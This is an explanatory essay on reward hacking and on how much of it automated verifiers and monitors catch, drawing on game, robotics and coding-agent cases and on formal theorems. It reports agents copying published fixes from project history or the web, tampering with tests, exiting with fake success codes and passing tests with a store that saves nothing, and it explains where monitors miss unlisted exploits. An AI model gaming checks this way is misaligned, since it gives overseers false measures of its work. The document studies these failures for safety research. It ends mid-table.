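# Reward hacking and how much of it automated verifiers catch

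## Specifications, verifiers and the exploits they miss

In reward hacking, an AI system earns a high score by satisfying the check on its work instead of doing the work. The check is usually automatic, such as a suite of software tests, the score counter of a game, a proof checker, or a second AI model acting as judge. Developers rely on automatic checks because training takes far more graded attempts than people could read. Reward hacking is also called specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues defined in *Specification gaming* (2020) as satisfying "the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome".

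### Two early examples and a recent one

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) described an agent (a program that chooses its actions step by step) learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players understand that the goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a higher score would mean more progress around the course. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, its scores averaged 20% above those of human players.

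The other classic example is DeepMind's block-stacking arm. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. An arm that moves at random almost never stacks anything, so it learned nothing when only finished stacks were rewarded. They therefore added partial credit. The arm earned 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the brick, 0.25 for lifting it and 1 for finishing the stack. The brick counted as lifted when it was at least 3 cm above the table, which, they wrote, "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". But one version of the reward used the wrong reference point on the brick, and the agent got the credit for a grasp by flipping the brick over.

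Krakovna and colleagues identify that point as the brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick is flipped. They write that a fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Such conditions are easy to write once the exploit is known. Rules about the brick's faces would not have fixed another failure Popov's team met, in which the agent never stacked the brick because stacking would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived.

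SWE-Bench Pro is a benchmark of fixed, graded tasks that the company Scale AI built from problems programmers had already solved in real projects. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes one run on a task from Ansible, a tool for administering computers. The agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, searched the project's stored history and found the later change in which Ansible's developers had solved the problem. It displayed the full solution and copied it. The tests passed, and the run received full credit.

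Anyone watching the boat could see that something had gone wrong, but here the fault lies entirely in how the agent got its answer. The benchmark was meant to measure whether an agent can repair software, and this run measured whether it can find an existing repair. No test of the finished code can show whether the agent wrote the repair or found it.

### What training does with a passed check

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. The designers' intention affects training only through the score. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a mathematical study of such training, states that the verifier rewards every accepted response, whether correct or hacked. An exploit that works once therefore becomes slightly more common, and each further success makes it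 more common still.

Rogero (2026) writes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that early systems found exploits more or less by accident, and training reinforced them, whereas recent models sometimes reason in writing about how to fool the grader before they do it. Better training can also make the same flaw more harmful. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would have missed, so the weaker one ends up closer to what the designer wanted.

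A new model does not necessarily hack more than the one before it. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested current models on 25 scenarios that offered a chance to cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and at least 10% for models from several other developers. The leading models' rates are low, but they cover only situations that someone thought to test.

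### The vocabulary

A *specification* is the written or coded statement of what counts as success: an instruction, a test suite, a scoring rule or a formal property. A *verifier* is an automated check whose result is taken as the measure of success in training or evaluation. In CoastRunners, the scoring rule is the specification, and the verifier is the program that adds up the points, which it did without error. A *monitor* is a separate automated system that reads an AI's outputs or transcripts and flags suspected exploits but does not define success.

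An *exploit* is a way to satisfy the verifier without doing the intended task, and reward hacking is the use of exploits, whether or not the system knows that it is departing from the task. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly holds that an evaluation's measurement goes wrong when a model violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model's own intent was. Luo and colleagues use a narrower definition. They call a pass a violation only if the evidence shows that the agent knowingly used a concrete bypass and that the bypass affected the grade. They call any other pass that does not reflect the intended skill "unearned". One agent in their data fetched a web page, received only the opening words of an article, and claimed that the article confirmed an item as number 17 on its list. The agent passed, but Luo and colleagues did not count this as a violation because nothing showed that it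 had made up the claim to exploit a weakness in the grading. The broader term *accepted error* covers any wrong output that the verifier passes, whether by accident or by exploit.

An *exploit class* is a group of exploits that work by the same mechanism. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, lists classes such as tampering with the tests or their expected outputs and writing code that fits only the visible tests. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a cruder mechanism, a single line that ends the test process with a success code before any test has run.

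How finely to divide exploits into classes is a matter of judgement. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, examined 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro for the coding-tool company Cursor. The agent looked up the fix on the public web in 57% of the runs and found it in the project's stored history in 9%. Both are ways of copying a published answer, but deleting the history prevents only the second, so a designer who treats them as one class will overestimate how much protection the deletion gives.

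*Coverage* is the range of exploit classes that a verifier or monitor catches at all. *Recall* is the share of exploits in a given population that it catches. A *false alarm* is honest work that it rejects or flags as an exploit, and the two can be hard to tell apart. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes an agent at the AI developer Poolside that, while working on an image-rendering task, found a small program for a similar problem on the author's website and took inspiration from it. Relating a new problem to solved ones is ordinary engineering, so a monitor that flagged every such search would often raise false alarms.

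Counting exploits requires checking the verifier's verdicts with an *audit*, a slower, independent judgement of whether an output really does the task. Jain's auditor was an AI agent that read the problem and the whole transcript but not the result, so a pass could not sway it. Audits are sometimes wrong too. Two of the Scale AI authors separately labelled 39 passing runs and agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 of them, with one consistently harsher than the other.

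### Four outcomes

Work is either honest or an exploit, and the verifier either passes or rejects it.

| | Verifier passes it | Verifier rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest work that does the task** | Correct pass | False alarm |
| **Exploit** | Missed exploit | Caught exploit |

Recall is the number of caught exploits divided by the number of all exploits, so it depends only on the bottom row. A verifier that rejects everything has 100% recall but is useless, so a recall figure needs to be reported with a false-alarm figure. The table excludes honest attempts that fail at the task. Rejecting such an attempt is correct, and passing it is an accepted error that occurred by accident.

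Test suites can be too strict or too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro which estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests require implementation details that the instructions never mention, so they reject working code. Others check so little of the requested feature that they accept an incomplete fix. Human reviewers chose this second fault as the main one in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while an automated pipeline with a final check by a researcher put the share at 4.1%.

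A model's measured ability can depend heavily on how evaluators score the exploits they find. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement.

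### How 80% becomes 10%

Suppose a model produces 100 exploits. Eighty belong to class A, such as replacing the tests, and the verifier catches all of them. The other 20 belong to class B, such as copying a published answer, and the verifier misses all of them. The verifier's recall is 80%.

The verifier rejects every class A exploit, so only the 20 class B exploits earn a reward, and continued training reinforces class B. Some time later the model again produces 100 exploits, but now 10 are class A and 90 are class B. The verifier still catches only the class A exploits, so its recall is 10%.

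Nobody has touched the verifier. Its coverage is the same as before, one class out of two, and so is its performance within each class. In symbols, if $w_c$ is the share of exploits that belong to class $c$, and $r_c$ is the share of that class which the verifier catches, then

$$\text{recall} = \sum_c w_c\, r_c .$$

At the start this gives a recall of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and later 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. Only the weights $w_c$ changed, and they describe the model and its situation. Recall therefore depends on both the verifier and the population of exploits, so a recall figure is incomplete without a description of that population. A tester who planted only class A exploits would have measured 100% recall both times.

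A recall figure measured on one model's exploits does not carry over to the next model's, because the real population of exploits changes. Luo and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.7 with the later Claude Fable 5 on 49 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that both had passed. On 25 tasks only the newer model had committed a violation, and on one task only the older model had. The overall violation rate rose from 24% to 73%, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 on a slightly different set of tasks. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better alignment, because access to the stored history and the network may have differed between the runs, but the cause hardly matters for measuring recall.

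Repairing the environment also changes which exploits agents try. When Adams and colleagues deleted the stored history from their tasks, agents searched for the fixes on GitHub, the site that hosts most public code. When GitHub was blocked, they tried web archives and package registries. Poolside's monitors, which are AI judges with written criteria for each known hack, did well on the hacks they targeted, but the team notes that this approach can catch only known forms.

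### Why a rising pass rate is no evidence

During training, developers watch the pass rate, the share of attempts that the verifier accepts. It counts everything in the left-hand column of the table, both correct passes and missed exploits. Recall depends on how exploits divide between the two cells of the bottom row. The pass rate can therefore rise while recall rises, falls or stays the same.

In the invented example, the model makes 1,000 attempts, of which 400 are honest solutions that pass and 100 are exploits. With recall at 80%, the verifier misses 20 exploits and the pass rate is 42%. A month later, the pass rate is 51%. The model may have become better at the task, with 490 honest solutions and the same 20 missed exploits. Or it may have barely improved, with 420 honest solutions, while recall dropped to 10% and the verifier missed 90 exploits. Both cases give 510 passes and 490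 rejections, so those totals cannot distinguish them, and there is a proof that a verifier's own record cannot reveal its errors.

Poolside encountered this while training its Laguna M.1 model. Over one weekend, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 20%, to about 64%, enough for first place on the public leaderboard. Adams and colleagues grew suspicious because no other benchmark showed the same jump. They read the transcripts and found the agent searching the stored history for solutions.

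The same problem distorts comparisons between models. On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, Jain found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max led the older Opus 4.6, at its highest setting, by 14.8 points. After Cursor removed the stored history and restricted internet access, the lead shrank to 6.0 points. The size of such a drop doesn't show how many successes were exploits. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, but the same restrictions lowered its score only from 87.1% to 73.0%, so it could evidently pass many of those tasks without copying.

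A verifier can also underrate a model. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tracked the verifier's score and the true score through 15 training runs. In the hacked runs, the gap between them widened from the first steps. When the verifier's errors were random noise that lowered scores, the trained model was better than its training signal indicated.

Real training runs, unlike invented examples, don't come with a known number of exploits. The nine cases below test how much we can learn without that number. They begin with software repair, where the tests can miss part of what the request intended, and end with machine-checked proofs, where the checking is exact but the specification can still be wrong. The cases in between cover attempts to measure recall, including figures for real monitors, and to keep it high as the model and its exploits change. The hardest test is an exploit from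 a class that nobody had listed, and real examples of this appeared in 2026.

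## Software repair tasks and what is lost between intention and test

AI developers take many of their graded coding tasks from old discussions in open-source projects. Someone reports a bug, others discuss it, a programmer writes a fix, and the project's maintainers accept it. An AI company later turns the exchange into an automatically graded task. The people involved weren't writing a specification for a machine, and the tests don't check everything they wanted.

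### From a maintainer's wish to a pass or fail

*The Verification Horizon* describes how Alibaba's Qwen Team builds such tasks in bulk. An automated pipeline collects pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that are linked to an issue (a written bug report or feature request). It separates each accepted change into the repair and the tests the developers wrote for it, then restores the project to its state before the repair. The agent receives this old code and an instruction taken from the written description. When the agent finishes, a script runs the developers' tests, and the pass-or-fail result is the reward.

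The pipeline also checks the script. With the developers' tests in place, the script must fail on the old code and pass once the developers' own repair is applied. If it doesn't, another agent reworks it. This check shows that the tests can distinguish one correct program from one incorrect one. But an agent attempting the task will usually write a different program from either, and the check doesn't show whether the tests will grade that program correctly.

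Some of the intention can be missing from the issue itself. One instruction in the Qwen Team's examples contains a mention of an encoding problem with a table, a pointer to a private Slack channel and a promise of more detail later. The tests check for a specific integer overflow at index 64, which no outsider could have guessed. Another instruction reads, in full, "do-while loop", but its tests also require two operators unrelated to loops.

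More information is lost when a task is separated from its original context. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from SymPy, a mathematics library. The original pull request fixed three separate faults in one function. The task description covers only the last of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fix the described fault and still fail.

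The tests can also require things that the task description doesn't mention. One task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, calls for diagrams that use type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which isn't in the description, so a working solution that names its function differently fails at the import. In one of the Qwen Team's examples, the tests require an output message that includes the developers' spelling mistake. In another, the instruction describes a program that won't load when an optional library is missing, but the tests check plasma physics.

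OpenAI points out in its later audit of SWE-Bench Pro that people wrote these issues and pull requests for each other, often during a long exchange. The developers wrote the tests to validate one particular change. They weren't careless, because nobody had asked them to write tests that could grade every possible solution.

### Judging the tasks before training on them

The Qwen Team tries to remove bad tasks by checking whether each instruction expresses the intended task clearly enough to attempt and whether the tests match the instruction.

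An AI agent judges both the instruction and the tests. It receives the task description, the test script and a working copy of the project, where it can open files and run commands. It grades the instruction from 0 (well defined) to 3 (nearly impossible to understand) and labels the tests as consistent with the instruction, stricter or more lenient. The agent runs several times, and the majority verdict is used.

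The Qwen Team compared the judge's answers with human labels for a set of tasks. Precision is the share of tasks approved by the judge that people also approved. Recall, in this comparison, is the share of tasks people approved that the judge also approved, and doesn't measure how many exploits were caught. These definitions assume that "clear" and "matching" are the positive answers, as the label names suggest. All three rows use Qwen-Max as the underlying model, with three votes.

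| What the judge receives | Clear instruction: precision / recall | Matching tests: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
| The task and worked examples | 100% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 78.7% |
| The task, worked examples and the developers' repair | 100% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

Unclear instructions are easy to spot, but mismatched tests are much harder because the judge has to work out from source code what the tests exercise. Even when the judge had the developers' repair, about a quarter of the tasks it approved had tests that people considered mismatched. The benchmark also looks small. All the figures for matching tests are consistent with 47 well-matched tasks. If that is the count, a single task moves recall by two percentage points, so the differences between the rows deserve little weight.

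A filter that misses some bad tasks can still be useful. On SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro, the Qwen Team's model trained on the filtered tasks did better than one trained without the filter, and the two did about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. Bad tasks were much more common among those that no attempt had solved. A developer who sees only pass rates would mistake these bad tasks for the hardest ones.

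### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had already tried to remove bad tasks by hand. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, took its problems from 12 Python projects. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers checking each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Over the next 18 months, companies used it as a standard measure of coding ability.

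In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, the ones its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team re-checked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% the tests enforced details of one implementation, as in the pylint task. In 18.8% the tests checked for functions that the description never mentioned, as in the SymPy task. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

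OpenAI audited problems that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are one cause of repeated failure, so the 59.4% figure can't be taken as the error rate of the whole benchmark. OpenAI found flaws in 82 of the 138 problems it audited, which means at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed. It did not examine the other 362. The audit is good evidence about tests that reject correct programs, but it provides almost none about tests that accept wrong ones, because those tests produce passes and the sample excluded problems that o3 passed every time.

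Unfair tests cause a second problem, because a model can pass them if it has already seen the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter named `edit_only` that the description does not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had introduced such a parameter around version 4.1, so the benchmark rewarded it for remembering Django's release notes.

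OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation after finding many broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro too.

### Shortcuts through a sound test

Even when the instruction is clear and the tests match it, an agent can pass by copying the published repair, as Claude Opus 4.7 did on the Ansible task. The Qwen Team used an automated reviewer to check the records of training attempts by its model Qwen-Turbo for seven kinds of suspicious behavior. The team had already hardened the environment by deleting later changes from the projects' stored histories and cutting off the network for tasks that did not need it. The pass rate across all attempts was 59.99%.

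| Behavior | Share of attempts | Pass rate | Difference from overall rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving the published solution | 4.32% | 72.34% | +12.35 |
| Looking up information about the fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% | +1.70 |
| Searching the project's stored history | 21.11% | 56.55% | −3.44 |
| Shaping the code around the grader's expected workings | 8.78% | 56.39% | −3.60 |
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | −8.37 |
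| Changing the tests or their expected outputs | 3.69% | 47.29% | −12.70 |
| Changing the test machinery or its settings | 8.25% | 41.47% | −18.52 |

Only the two behaviors that bring in a solution from outside are associated with more passes. The Qwen Team concludes that hardening the environment removed much of the advantage of the other five, while an agent that actively searches for the answer still benefits. The row on stored history is consistent with this, because the team had removed the later fixes from that history.

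These differences don't show how much each trick affects an agent's chance of passing, though. An agent that is stuck has more reason to tamper with the tests, so a low pass rate may only mean that the task was hard. The correlations between behavior and passing are also weak, with none further from zero than 0.113 on a scale from −1 to 1. And the categories include some fairly innocent work. The Qwen Team's own example of changing the tests is an agent that added a new test file, apparently to reproduce the fault, and left the existing tests unchanged.

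The team added a monitor to the training to remove the advantage of copying. It records each attempt's commands, network requests, opened and edited files, and final code, and compares them with a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original pull request. A match lowers the reward. An AI reviewer periodically reads a sample of recent attempts, mostly ones that passed or set off the monitor, and the team adds new shortcuts that keep recurring to the list. Changing the environment alone would not have been enough, because agents can work around a blocked website.

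The Qwen Team calls an attempt a "hacked" resolution if it passes the tests but also sets off the monitor. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, 28.57% of attempts were hacked resolutions for the model trained without the monitor, compared with 0.56% for the model trained with it. Passes that did not set off the monitor rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so the model trained without the monitor would look better on test results alone.

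The introduction to *The Verification Horizon* credits both the quality judge and the monitor for the fall to 0.56%, but the experiment varied only the monitor. The Qwen Team measured its own model and used the same monitor to train the model and to identify clean passes. If the model had found a shortcut that was not on the list, every use of it would have counted as clean. The experiment therefore shows that training against the monitor nearly eliminated the behavior that the monitor detects. It doesn't measure the monitor's recall, which would require an audit of the passes counted as clean.

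Clean passes rose by 20 points. The Qwen Team believes the model learned to solve tasks whose solutions it used to copy, but it may also have learned shortcuts that look clean. The reported numbers are compatible with a mixture of the two. Undiscovered shortcuts seem unlikely to account for the whole gain, because a reviewer was regularly reading the passing attempts.

### Why contracts and laws have gaps

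Economists and lawyers have mostly given up hope that careful writing can leave nothing out in their own fields. Software tests may have the same limit, although the gaps in these tasks may only reflect sloppiness that more careful people could avoid.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function with a contract. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation. Real contracts fall short because people can't think of every situation, because thinking, drafting and enforcement cost money, and because courts can't observe or verify some of what matters. Even a simple contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop. Each reason has a counterpart in reward design, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude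 that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Incomplete contracts between people still work, partly because a court can supply the missing terms from law and custom. A script that runs a test suite has no way to fill in requirements the tests leave out. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) also adopts an economic argument from Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 work that agents shift their effort toward the parts of a job that are measured, which is a reason to expect problems in the parts that are not.

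But the argument from incomplete contracting depends on how much effort and foresight it takes to specify a task fully, and the effort required can change. OpenAI observes that newer models can inspect prompts, tests and edge cases at a depth that used to be impractical, so flaws are now easier to find. Incomplete contracting is a good reason to expect gaps in a large collection of tasks, but it doesn't show that any particular small task must have one.

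The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart goes further and argues that the intention itself may be unfinished. His example, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars and buses, but the lawmakers did not foresee a child with an electric toy car. Hart calls this "relative ignorance of fact". They also never decided how much quiet they would give up for children's play, which he calls "relative indeterminacy of aim". Better drafting could not have expressed a decision they never made, so somebody has to choose when the case comes up. Hart says that rules have an open texture, meaning that they settle ordinary cases but leave borderline ones undecided.

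Most exploits, however, are clear cases of passing the tests, as a copied repair is. They resemble the example in Lon Fuller's 1958 reply to Hart, which Schauer (2008) reconstructs in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. In that example, a group of patriots wants to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense of the word, yet it is far from obvious that the rule against vehicles should keep it out. Fuller's point was that nobody can apply even the clear part of a rule without knowing its purpose, and a test script does not include that purpose.

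Hart qualifies his own argument by noting that the inability to anticipate varies from one field of conduct to another. A rule against killing works well because few circumstances change our view of killing, and the exceptions are simple to state. Software tasks vary in the same way. Almost everyone agrees on what it means to sort a list, but a request to make a web page pleasant to use may have no settled meaning until somebody sees the page.

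Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, extend the argument to programming agents. They distinguish a requirement gap, between what people want and what they wrote down, from a model gap, between the conditions assumed in testing and those in the real world. In their main example, an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. The agent's version was six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it stored nothing. The benchmark used predictable values, so the program regenerated them on demand. Krentsel and colleagues admit that they hadn't written down that the store must save its data, a requirement few people would think to state.

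### What the theorem on reward hacking proves

The arguments from contracts and law rest on experience, whereas *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) offers a proof. *The Verification Horizon* cites that paper for its claim that reward hacking is "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimization towards an imperfect objective", but the theorem is weaker than that claim.

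Their introductory example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where cleaning each room is truly worth 1. If the reward counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is worth more. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is also incomplete, but it is harmless if the robot simply picks a set of rooms, because it never ranks a worse choice above a better one. If the robot can act at random, however, the same reward ranks cleaning the attic on half of all days (reward 0.5, true value 0.5) above cleaning the kitchen every day (reward 0, true value 1).

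The general setting is a finite Markov decision process. This is an environment with finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, every state reachable, and fixed probabilities for what follows each action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the total discounted reward that policy $\pi$ can expect under two reward functions, one the true objective and the other a proxy. The pair is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

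$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If there is no such pair of policies, the two reward functions are unhackable. A reward function is trivial on a set of policies if it gives every policy in the set the same score, and two reward functions are equivalent on the set if they rank its policies identically. Theorem 1 states that, in any such environment, if a set of policies contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on the whole set are equivalent on it.

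Roughly, a set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy and every other policy with close enough action probabilities. The set of all policies contains one, and so does the set of policies that score within any fixed distance of the best, so ignoring bad policies does not help.

The reason is geometric. The expected reward of a policy is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

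where $R(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ and $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the policy takes that action there, with later times counting for less. This sum is linear in the visit counts $F^{\pi}$. Inside an open set one can change the visit counts a little in any direction that the environment allows. If two linear functions do not rise in exactly the same direction, there is always some direction in which one rises while the other falls. A small step that way produces the two policies in the definition.

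Skalse and colleagues prove that, for finite sets of policies, every reward function can be paired with another non-trivial one that is not equivalent to it, such that the pair is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a mistake in the conditions for this result, which should require that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line.

Theorem 1 shows that there are two policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order, but it does not cover training, and Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts an inversion of any size. It also counts policies the proxy underrates as well as those it overrates, so a policy that would solve climate change but scores badly at washing dishes makes a dishwashing reward hackable, even though no robot will find that policy while learning to wash dishes. They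 call their definition arguably too strict.

The theorem's main condition, that the set of policies contains an open set, may not hold for a language model. A network with a fixed number of weights can produce only a thin slice of the possible policies over every text it might read, and that slice need not contain an open set. For infinite sets that contain none, Skalse and colleagues give one example where a harmless proxy exists and another where the same construction fails. The theorem's conclusion might well hold for real models, but it does not follow directly.

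Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a narrower definition of reward hacking in 2024. It assumes a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, and it counts as hacking only cases where the best policy for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward functions cannot be hacked in this sense. A developer who only needs the trained policy to be no worse than the reference therefore has more reason for hope than Theorem 1 suggests.

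### What Rice's theorem rules out

In a footnote, *The Verification Horizon* cites a second theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in the 1950s. It applies to properties that depend on what a program does rather than how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

For example, no checker can determine for every program whether it sorts lists correctly. If one could, then given any program P, we could write a new program that runs P, discards the result and then sorts its list. The new program sorts correctly exactly when P halts, so the checker could be used to determine whether any given program halts. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do that.

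Rice's theorem rules out only a verifier that decides correctly for every program. A verifier can avoid accepting any wrong program by rejecting whatever it cannot establish, though it will then reject some correct programs too. Engineers have proved real systems correct in this way, including the operating-system kernel seL4. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, use Rice's theorem to show that nobody can decide in general whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but observe that one can still build models out of parts with proofs. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, doubts the impossibility claim, arguing that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether one can decide that an arbitrary machine has a given trait.

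A more basic problem with the footnote is that Rice's theorem is about checking programs against an exactly stated property, while the Qwen Team argues that nobody has stated the intention exactly. Even a checker that could decide everything would have passed the store that stored nothing, because the requirements didn't include storing.

### Do verifiers have to be rebuilt?

The Qwen Team concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow", and that developers must keep rebuilding their verifiers as models improve. Its other experiments support this. When a judge graded web pages from screenshots and source code, models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. A judge that clicked through each page in a live browser did not have this weakness. For whole programs written from scratch, the team used an AI evaluator,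 which sometimes repaired a program's faults before grading it. Better instructions raised the rate at which the evaluator picked the best of several programs, reaching 67.4% with the fourth version, but a fifth version with more rules lowered it to 59.6%.

The best objection is that a stronger model only finds flaws the verifier had from the start, so if the verifier has no flaws of a given kind, greater capability doesn't help the model find one. Krentsel and colleagues separate out an evaluation gap, which opens when a check accepts a program that violates the written requirements under the assumed conditions. For fixed requirements and conditions, a sound proof closes that gap, even for a much more capable model. "No fixed reward function" is therefore too strong, because a task with a precise and complete statement, such as sorting, could keep the same verifier forever.

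The Qwen Team also did not test the claim directly. It compared a monitor with a growing list of patterns against no monitor at all. Including a monitor with a frozen list would have shown how much of the benefit came from rebuilding the list. The results do not rule out that one good list drawn up at the start would have done nearly as well.

The conclusion still mostly holds for tasks taken from real projects, because the failures there lie in the requirements. A proof that the key-value store met its written requirements would not have supplied the missing one. Somebody had to notice that the store was empty and write a new requirement. Neither Skalse's theorem nor Rice's can settle the empirical question of whether people will stop finding such gaps after enough rounds of attack and repair, or keep finding them with each new model.

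## Training on an imperfect verifier: why its own record cannot reveal its errors

People have to notice a gap in a verifier before they can repair it. The record of a training run contains every prompt, response and verdict, but *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, by Christian Moya, Elliott Thornley and Guang Lin, proves that this record is not enough to reveal the verifier's errors, however long it grows. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training in which an automated check supplies the score.

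### The model

For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the verifier gives a reward $R(x,y)$, which is 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it. Training uses this reward but not the response's true correctness, $c(x,y)$, which is 1 if the response does the task and 0 if it doesn't.

Every response is then correct ($R=1$, $c=1$), hacked ($R=1$, $c=0$) or rejected ($R=0$). Moya, Thornley and Lin call every incorrect response that the verifier accepts a hack, even if the error is accidental. Let $p_G$, $p_H$ and $p_N$ be the probabilities that the AI model produces a correct, hacked or rejected response. The pass rate is $p = p_G + p_H$, and the hacked share of accepted responses is $q = p_H/p$.

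The proofs assume that the verifier and the mix of prompts stay fixed, and that the verifier never rejects a correct response. They also idealise training by assuming that the model's parameters $\theta$ move continuously in the direction $g_R$ that raises the pass rate fastest, whereas real training takes finite steps based on small samples. Under this rule the pass rate can never fall, but the hacked share can rise or fall.

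The second assumption is false for many real test suites, including those OpenAI audited. Dropping it doesn't help the developer, though, because the verifier could then be wrong in more ways.

### When the hacked share grows

Correct responses and hacks earn the same reward, so one might expect training to leave the balance between them alone. It usually doesn't, because a change to the parameters affects many responses at once. Let $\bar s_G$ be the gradient of $\log p_G$, the direction in which correct responses gain probability fastest in proportion to what they have, and define $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ in the same way. The hacked share grows exactly when

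$$\underbrace{(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)}_{\text{correctness-to-hack leakage}} + \underbrace{q\,\lVert\bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}} > 0 .$$

Hack bias arises because hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted responses. It is never negative, and it is larger when hacks are common or differ a lot from correct work.

Leakage is the side effect that learning to avoid rejected responses has on the balance between hacks and honest solutions. If most rejected programs crash, and hacks crash even less often than honest solutions, then learning not to crash favors hacks and leakage is positive. When the side effect favors honest solutions, leakage is negative and curbs hacking.

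In the simplest example there is one prompt with one response of each kind, and each response has its own adjustable score. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is $2q$, so the hacked share grows whenever it is above one half. Solving the equations from a start of 20% correct, 30% hacked and 50% rejected gives this course:

| | Correct | Hacked | Rejected | Pass rate | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
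| Start | 20% | 30% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Correct responses near their peak | 28% | 56% | 16% | 84% | 67% |
| Later | 14% | 85% | 1% | 99% | 86% |

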